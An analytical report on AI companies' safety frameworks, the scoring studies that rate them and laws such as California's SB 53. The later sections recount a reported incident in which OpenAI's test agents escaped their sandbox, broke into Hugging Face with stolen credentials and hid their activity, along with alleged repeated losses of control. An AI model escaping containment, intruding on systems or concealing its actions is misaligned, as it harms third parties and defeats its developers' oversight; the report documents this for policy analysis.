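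xAI's next case was closer. Gallagher writes that the company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with "an honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". The words "just below the threshold" make sense only if 49% is the rate of lying, since the threshold is a limit on lies. If the model had been honest only 49% of the time, it could have lied in as many as 51% of cases and broken the limit. Gallagher almost certainly means a dishonesty rate, and on that reading xAI complied.

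The model lied in 49% of cases, just under xAI's limit of 50%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points either way, so this score doesn't establish that the true rate is below the limit. A company can also keep adjusting a model until it just passes, and the score alone doesn't show whether xAI did so. It is also odd to call a model safe enough when it lies in almost half of the cases designed to elicit lies, but that is an objection to where xAI set the limit.

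### The missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra

The fourth dispute concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 with regulators in mind. In it, OpenAI says it will rate each new model from tier one to tier three on four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each tier calls for particular safeguards.

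OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three system cards gives a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project counted this as at least three violations of California law within the year. The complaint attracted attention because of Astra, but it also covers the GPT-5.6 releases.

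OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that it shares its findings through system cards and frameworks. It again called the Preparedness Framework its foundation, and said the newer framework explains how the company's practices align with specific regulations.

That reply is strongest for cyberattacks, where Astra's Critical rating under the Preparedness Framework gives readers at least as much information as a tier would. It is much weaker for loss of control, which, according to the Midas Project, the framework doesn't assess as a separate category. The Astra system card therefore gave readers no tier for that risk, which the Hugging Face break-in had just illustrated.

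It is easy to confirm that the tiers are missing, but whether that broke a commitment depends on what OpenAI promised. Fortune describes OpenAI as having committed to publish the assessments. If that is right, leaving out the tiers was a breach even if the company had assigned them internally. If OpenAI promised only to assign tiers, it may have done so privately. Its reply to Fortune didn't say whether the tiers existed, though it could easily have said so if they did.

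The company's description of the newer framework as an explanation is also hard to accept. A company that writes that it "will" do something to every new model has made a promise, even if its lawyers think of the document as a guide for regulators.

### Who decides when the rule is unclear

Only xAI's breach is clear from the rule and the score. Whether OpenAI broke its rules with GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how one reads a table, and the critics' reading is stronger. For the missing tiers and Deep Think, the main problem is that outsiders don't know what the company did.

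A neutral body would therefore have needed different powers in each case. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it could have settled the main question by reading a few pages, provided its interpretation was binding on OpenAI. For Deep Think, it would have needed Google's records to see which model was running and which tests that model had passed. For the missing tiers, it would have had to ask OpenAI whether the company had assigned any and why the system cards didn't include them. For xAI, it would have needed the power to stop the release, since the case required little interpretation.

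At present OpenAI does all of this itself. It wrote the rule about misalignment, found it ambiguous, decided what it meant, and had its own advisory group confirm that the model fell outside it. The framework also gives that group the final say when it is unclear whether a model is covered at all. None of this shows bad faith, and people inside OpenAI know best what they meant, but they were also deciding whether their employer could release a model that Nolan described as part of an effort to regain its lead in AI coding. OpenAI released the model on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

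That timing makes competition a plausible reason for not waiting, though no internal document or witness has confirmed it. Competition explains the missing tiers less well, since writing down a tier takes little time. It would explain them better if a high tier would have forced OpenAI to add safeguards that delayed the release.

Outsiders usually get the evidence too late to affect a launch. OpenAI published its note about the ambiguous wording on the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. When Fortune reported the complaint five days later, the company was already making the model available in the widely used programming tools Cursor, GitHub and VS Code.

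This arrangement also penalizes companies for being candid. The best evidence against OpenAI in February was its own admission that its monitoring fell short, and Mowshowitz worried that the company would suffer for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. Google disclosed much less about Deep Think, so its critics had little evidence to use. A body that could inspect records in private would reduce the advantage of disclosing little.

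Gallagher wants a system like the one for company accounts in the United States, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for licensed private bodies that would compete to develop ways of meeting goals set by government. She thinks auditors alone wouldn't be enough, because a company can write a framework so thin that the company will always pass. The policy writer Dean Ball, by contrast, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should take the lead.

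Ball's objection is stronger against writing new standards than against enforcing existing ones. In all four disputes the company had already chosen the standard, and a referee would only have needed to enforce it. The referee would have to work quickly, though. Accounting disputes can take months, and a developer whose rival is launching the same day will resent a week's delay.

A check just before public release would also have come too late for GPT-5.3-Codex. The disputed rule covers large-scale use inside OpenAI, and its staff were already using early versions of the model to help build later ones.

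## Scores given by outside reviewers

Several research groups have scored many companies on the same questions, rather than examining single releases. Most of the scores are low, but they measure different things, and a low score often isn't evidence that a company broke a promise.

### What companies did about their White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked sixteen companies against the 2023 commitments, including the fifteen that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not press reports or leaks. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the commitment described, and 0 if they didn't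 or if the researchers found no documents.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13%.

Salesforce's score shows how the method works. One commitment was to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. One of its two indicators was whether a company includes AI systems in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security holes. Salesforce said its programme helped it meet this commitment, but the researchers found nothing to indicate that the programme covered its AI systems, so they gave Salesforce 0 on that indicator. It also got 0 on the other indicator, and so 0% for the commitment. Its overall score was 15 out of 30, or 50%.

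If Salesforce had published one sentence saying that its AI systems were eligible, it would have scored 50% on the commitment and 53% overall, possibly without changing the programme. Its score of 0 could mean that Salesforce took credit for something it hadn't done, or only that it described its programme badly.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, although the paper gives inconsistent figures. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with eleven companies on zero, while the results section gives 23% and the detailed table shows ten zeros. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the table on all three indicators for weight security. Changing those marks to zeros produces both the 17% and the eleventh zero. The abstract's overall average of 53% seems to include Palantir's points, so its two averages probably come from different drafts of the scores.

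Both averages are very low, but companies have good reasons to keep thieves from learning how they protect their weights. Some of the sixteen also build few models of their own and have little to protect. Still, at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more.

The method can also make companies look better than they are. Four of the 30 indicators concern watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated sound and images, and companies that made no such models got the points anyway. Excluding that commitment lowers the average score to about 47%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never defined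 what would be enough.

The companies also promised the White House less than the scores suggest. The July 2023 version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, whether or not the commitments applied to it.

Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately before comparing their answers. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%, which they call substantial. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The whole team settled the other 117 scores by discussion. That is about seven indicators per company, or 24 percentage points of its score. OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, which means very little, but it leads Apple by 21,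 far too many for such disagreements to explain.

The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. As with the Seoul deadline, the companies competing hardest had the best record. They are also large and publish a lot, so their high scores may be unrelated to competition. The study covers a single date, so it can't show whether a company was doing less than before, or whether it would have done the same without promising anything.

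### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores take the companies' written commitments at face value and don't measure whether the companies kept them. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Saying the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may".

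Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the highest-scoring framework on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 75% on audits and 10% on thresholds, and another scored the reverse, a company that copied the better part of each would score 75% on both. A company that did this across all twelve frameworks and 65 criteria would score 54%.

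The imaginary framework's score is three times the median, which weakens the excuse that competition prevents companies from promising more. At least one of the twelve companies has already made each promise in it. But no company has made them all, and the combined cost of keeping them could be high. The scores measure only the wording of the promises, and some would cost far more to keep than others.

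Governance has the widest gap between the median framework, which scores 20%, and the imaginary framework made from the best available text, which scores 75%. Most companies scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. Neither measure requires a scientific breakthrough or many chips, so competition doesn't obviously explain why a company would leave it out, unless its leaders want to be free to overrule their safety staff when a launch is at stake.

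Even the imaginary framework scores only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The more likely explanation here is that nobody knows how to do this well, but the companies have released models anyway.

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational, and it borrowed them from industries that had decades to learn from their accidents. SaferAI also discloses in a footnote that it helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 may have ranked high just because SaferAI advised it on how to meet SaferAI's own criteria.

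One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the part on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team kept revising until few disagreements remained. It published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any score. But the reviewers were checking existing scores, so the process doesn't show how often independent readers would have agreed.

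A framework can also score well without being safe. The researchers checked whether a company had set capability thresholds, for example, but not whether those thresholds were low enough to catch a dangerous model before release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which received the top score, dates from before the company dropped its pause pledge.

### Grades from a panel of experts

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to judge both what AI companies write and what they do. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organized it under 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters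 to numbers, with 3.0 for a B and 2.0 for a C, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

The table compares these grades with the results of the other two studies. A dash means that a study didn't cover the company.

| Company | Index, winter 2025 | Index, July 2026 | Framework text | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 80% |
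| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | 33% | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | 20% | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 67% |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | – | – |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 16% | – |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | – | – |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – | – |

The institute seems to round down. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. (The index's text calls OpenAI's grade a C+, but its table has a C.)

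Only Meta improved on its winter grade, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek got worse ones. The companies' conduct may not be the only reason, because since the winter edition the institute had added indicators for major safety incidents and military use of AI, and the panel had gained a member. OpenAI's drop is small enough that either of these changes could explain it. xAI's grade fell further, but xAI had also stopped answering the institute's survey, so the panel had less information about it.

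According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or voided their pause pledges. This criticism is more relevant than the index's grades to whether companies have gone back on their commitments. The summary attributes it to "reviewers", but the detailed results attribute the points about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single reviewer. Anyone can check the criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic against the old and new texts, which largely support it. For Meta, the evidence is one expert's brief comment, which is weaker support than the headlines implied.

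Another comment in the index says Anthropic's retreat undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic still got a B- for its framework, the best grade in that area, because the grade covers the whole document and reviewers thought Anthropic's was the most detailed. A company can therefore drop the promise that mattered most to outsiders and still get the highest grade.

The reviewers also found gaps in testing. None of the nine companies had run trials with human participants, the slowest of the dangerous-capability tests, on its current flagship model. A company in a hurry would be tempted to skip these trials, but they are also expensive, which is another reason to skip them. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model widely before outsiders finished testing it. Much the same had happened with GPT-5.3-Codex.

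The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts agreed. A C could mean that every expert gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F.

### The examiner's own views

The institute is itself an advocacy group. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when the index came out that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. One of its reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose lawyer Nathan Calvin had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. That may well be true, since strong opinions about AI aren't a conflict, but a panel chosen by another organization might have been more lenient.

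Some indicators also measure agreement with the institute more than safety. One records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could refuse to sign it and still test its models properly. Another records whether a company answered the institute's survey.

These preferences probably affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank. Wang and colleagues, university researchers who used yes-or-no indicators, also placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta. A reader could therefore reasonably doubt that OpenAI deserves a C rather than a B, but still accept that it does more than Mistral.

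Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models' weights openly, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. This criticism is fair for at least one indicator, which measures whether a developer stops people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. That is very hard once anyone can download the weights. But open release doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework, which Mistral had promised to do in Seoul.

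### When silence counts as failure

All three scores depend mostly on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 when they found no evidence, although only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting. SaferAI gave no credit for good practices that a company's framework didn't mention. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey.

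Those five companies also received the five highest grades. Answering may have raised their grades, because it gave the panel more evidence and satisfied one of the indicators. Alternatively, companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. The grades don't show which explanation is right, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

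This adds to the disadvantage of being candid, as OpenAI was about GPT-5.3-Codex. A company that wants better scores has an incentive to publish a great deal, in firm language, about practices that outsiders can't check. SaferAI recognizes that its method may overrate companies that make detailed commitments but don't keep them. The method may also underrate companies that work carefully but publish little.

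The companies' order can also depend on what is measured. Meta beats Google DeepMind 21% to 20% on the text of its framework, partly because Google uses more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also scored conduct and research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The institute's panel also put Google DeepMind ahead. Both results can be right, because a company can write firmer promises than its competitor while doing less safety work. Percentages in different columns of the table aren't comparable, because they come from different standards. Meta's 67% on the White House commitments and 21% on its framework therefore don't show that it behaves better than it promises.

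The studies aren't fully independent. The institute's own panel graded the safety frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI had collected. The two studies both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest in this area, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were separate.

Nobody has established how well a good score predicts safety. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific assessment led by Yoshua Bengio, describes the effectiveness of the companies' safety measures as uncertain. SaferAI assumes that better frameworks reduce risk when it argues that copying the best passages would make companies safer. The assumption is plausible, but a framework could satisfy all 65 criteria and still fail to stop a dangerous release if executives ignored it.

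### Letting auditors see the records

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information will never be enough, because some important details are legitimately secret and others require expert interpretation. They propose that independent auditors check companies' safety claims using confidential records. The paper's many contributors include people from all three scoring efforts: Rishi Bommasani, who worked with Wang; Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI; and Robert Trager, a member of the institute's panel. Not every contributor endorses every claim, but people who have scored companies from the outside evidently see the limits of outside scoring.

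The auditors would examine the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They could inspect models and training processes, read records of decisions, see how the company divided its computing power and interview staff. The proposal defines four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors mainly assess a particular system and rely heavily on information from the company.
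- At level 2, they see more confidential material, take less on trust and consider risks across the whole company. The proposal recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- At level 3, they take still less for granted, but the methods for doing this don't yet exist.
- At level 4, also not yet possible, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Even level 2 would help resolve several disputes that public evidence has left open. Usage records could show how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received. Test logs could show how many days the testers had and which version of Gemini Deep Think used. Records of decisions might show whether executives discussed a rival's launch when they set a release date. None of the three scoring studies can provide that kind of evidence about competition.

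Auditors can also be under pressure to be lenient if the company they audit pays them and can replace them next year. The institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind already pay some of their outside testers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient one, and observe a waiting period before taking a job in the industry. They also want a nonprofit body, with government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

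The findings would also need regular updates because a company can change a model within days of an audit. The proposal therefore combines periodic reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with automated monitoring and new checks after a major release or incident. Auditors could give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publish a redacted version.

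The hardest part may be getting companies to agree to audits. A developer that volunteered for one would risk a delay and a bad report, which a competitor could avoid by refusing. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will change these incentives, for example by requiring an audit before a government agency can buy a model for defence or health care.

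## When a promise becomes a legal duty

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the law as the first of its kind in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 includes neither the audits nor the ban. Each company still writes its own framework, but the state can now sue if the company breaks it.

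### What SB 53 requires

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treats these companies as a separate category. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 and called the computing threshold an acceptable starting point, but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

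The statute reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and handles the risks of using its models internally. But the law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or which safeguards are good enough.

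The developer must then comply with what it has written. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments. Google's three-week delay in publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal now, unless calling the release an experiment exempted it from the law. Developers must also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, although a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

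SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this protection as covering disclosures to regulators or employers. It may not have helped Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI had fired him over his communications with METR, because METR is neither a regulator nor his employer.

Large developers must review their frameworks every year (ZwillGen, 2025) and may change them at any time. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The wording seems to allow Heron's developer to loosen a rule on 1 March, release Heron on 2 March, and publish the new version and justification at the end of the month. A court might not accept that, because until then the developer would have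 been breaking its only published framework.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Gallagher argues that this does little to deter companies of this size, and cites reports from early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was nearing $20 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The total penalty could be higher if a court counted many violations, but the law has no rule for counting them. A developer that skipped the same required test on five models might have broken the law once or five times.

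### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law is much closer to California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

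Illinois has an audit law, but California's SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. A company that uses them very little can comply by saying so.

The European Union's code of practice dates from 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they meet their binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, which can demand further information and test models itself. From 2 August 2026, the Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

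### Anthropic's second framework

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make fewer promises. Suppose Heron's developer has a 5% chance of breaking any given promise in a year, perhaps because a test runs late or someone misreads a procedure. If it makes 20 precise promises, it has a 64% chance of breaking at least one. If it makes three, the chance falls to 14%, even though the company is no more careful.

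On 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its existing, detailed Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the new framework "significantly thinner" and objects that it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The state can therefore directly enforce only the new framework, which commits Anthropic to much less than the RSP does. Gallagher expects other developers to copy this approach because even the company with the best reputation for safety treated the law as a reason to promise as little as possible.

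Anthropic gave a different account, saying it had endorsed SB 53 because it believed developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks. It praised the law for leaving them flexible in how they do so. It also said the RSP would continue to reflect what it considered best practice, even where that exceeded or differed from legal requirements. This makes some sense, since the RSP changed four times between February and July 2026, and a company still working out its thresholds may not want each attempt to become grounds for a lawsuit.

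But Anthropic had also supported the bill in 2025, arguing that without it developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic’s Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes the company's claim that under the law such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is accurate, but the law still allows a company to abandon a commitment openly, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge two months later.

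SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping the pledge even if the company had used the RSP as its legal framework. The law would only have required it to publish the new text and a justification, which it did anyway. The choice of document matters more for promises that Anthropic hasn't dropped. For example, if it fails to publish a Risk Report on time, California can penalize it for breaking its legal framework only if that framework contains the same promise.

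The fine's small size also makes it a less convincing explanation for the thin document. If $1 million is too little to make Anthropic obey a rule, it wouldn't deter the company from writing one either. Anthropic's lawyers may have worried more about an official finding that the company had broken the law, or about what an investigation would reveal.

OpenAI also wrote a second framework with regulators in mind, but it covers more risks than the voluntary one. This doesn't fit Gallagher's prediction very well, although OpenAI later described the document as an explanation of its practices.

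### Should the law set a minimum?

According to Gallagher, Dean Ball thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to set the standards, and he sees SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules as arguably a strength.

The history of the frameworks gives this argument a good deal of support. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests before anyone knew what passing meant. Less than two years after publishing its 2023 method for judging safeguards, OpenAI called it flawed. If California had written either approach into law in 2023, developers might have spent 2026 running tests they knew were poor, and could not have stopped until the legislature acted. A detailed statute can also favour large companies, which can afford more lawyers.

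Critics reply that the current arrangement lets companies set the standards they have to meet. Gallagher names three gaps in the law: it sets few minimum standards for what a framework must contain, requires no independent check that the company followed it, and does nothing to stop the company from weakening it. She thinks Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to meet, so adding only an independent check would change little there.

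The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gallagher agrees that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, and would have expert bodies write them under government supervision. Anthropic, too, wanted the law to require more detail about tests and safeguards than SB 53 does.

Some minimum standards would also take very little technical knowledge to write. A legislature could require developers to test the version of a model that they release, to name at least one result that would stop a release, and to publish any weakening of a rule 60 days before relying on it. None of these requirements would be obsolete now if they had been written in 2023. The waiting period would be especially useful because a company could no longer change a rule in the week it was about to delay a product. Urgent corrections would have to be exempt, though, and companies would probably argue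 that many changes were urgent.

Ball's argument is stronger against rules that limit how much risk is acceptable. A ban on "unreasonable risk", like the one in SB 1047, won't become outdated, but a developer can't know in advance what a court would consider unreasonable. More precise wording would again tie the law to tests that become obsolete.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for half a year, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it found out only when Hugging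 Face told it.

The company published its own account of the incident, though the law apparently didn't require it to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside the state's rules on disclosure and enforcement. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that this second requirement covered agents that hid their activity from OpenAI, but the wording is open to dispute.

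On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI company to do so. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

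This is consistent with the view that a company will accept limits if its rivals have to accept them too. OpenAI was already adding monitoring after the attack, so the amendment would have been less of a burden on it than on a competitor that had yet to start. The proposal still addressed a real gap, but its definition of a serious incident is narrow. California later alleged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. An attack like that would be at least as worrying as the one on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't meet the definition unless it also threatened a third party's information.

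Attorneys general elsewhere turned to older laws. On 3 August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the coalition thought the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

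### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. It was the first suit of its kind by an American state, according to TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı*, which draws on BBC reporting. The state brought two claims, neither under SB 53.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state often uses this law to protect consumers, and despite its name, it is not mainly about how companies treat their competitors. The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's argument that the potential harm from unsafe testing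 outweighs its social value.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI "consistently and aggressively moved forward" with tests despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. He also claims that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The distinction matters because ignoring the signs would have been a choice to carry on, rather than a failure of monitoring.

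Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by repeatedly making false promises of robust monitoring and of test environments secure enough to hold its models. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. On this reasoning, a company that tells the public it follows certain safety practices may be liable for deception if it doesn't, even without SB 53 and whichever document contains the promise. Anthropic's RSP may therefore carry more legal risk than its voluntary status suggests.

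Serious tests for dangerous capabilities depend on removing models' safeguards. This weakens the state's complaint, made by Bonta, that OpenAI deliberately does so during testing. The better criticism is that OpenAI ran models without safeguards in an environment they could escape from and didn't notice when they escaped.

The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, so Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" might give the mistaken impression that all 80 were similar attacks.

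California wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, including monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money or property obtained through it, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

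That last figure is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise, 200 customers would bring the penalty to $1 million, and OpenAI has far more customers than that. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company more than the penalties.

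OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. (It had also paused some training.)

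Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said that their models carried out attacks of this kind. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, but if every leading developer had the same weaknesses, the culture at one of them can't be the whole cause. Competition might have pushed them all to test dangerous models before they could contain them. They might also all have underestimated what the models could do, a mistake they would have made even without competition.

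Another lawsuit does target the industry. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They argue that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they don't fully understand, and they quote the companies' executives on how dangerous AI could be. But unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs using this law must show that they themselves lost money or property.

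No court appears to have ruled on either of the state's claims by late November. The latest news then was from 22 November, when Bonta repeated in his weekly newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### What a court could find out

Bonta's claim about OpenAI's culture is an allegation about motive, and the state has published little evidence for it. The state makes its factual allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase meaning it thinks they are true but may not yet be able to prove them. It alleges that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's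 response that "far more is required". If the state's description is fair, it can't have seen many of the internal records that would show why OpenAI made its decisions. OpenAI says it has been open with Bonta's office.

If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over such records and can question executives and engineers under oath. Wang and colleagues, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute had no such power when they scored the companies. An email sent before the attack might show that a manager knew about the escaped agents and kept the tests running to meet a deadline. Minutes might show that someone proposed a delay and an executive rejected it because Google or Anthropic was about to release a model. The records could instead show that engineers believed the test environment was secure and that no one had discussed a competitor.

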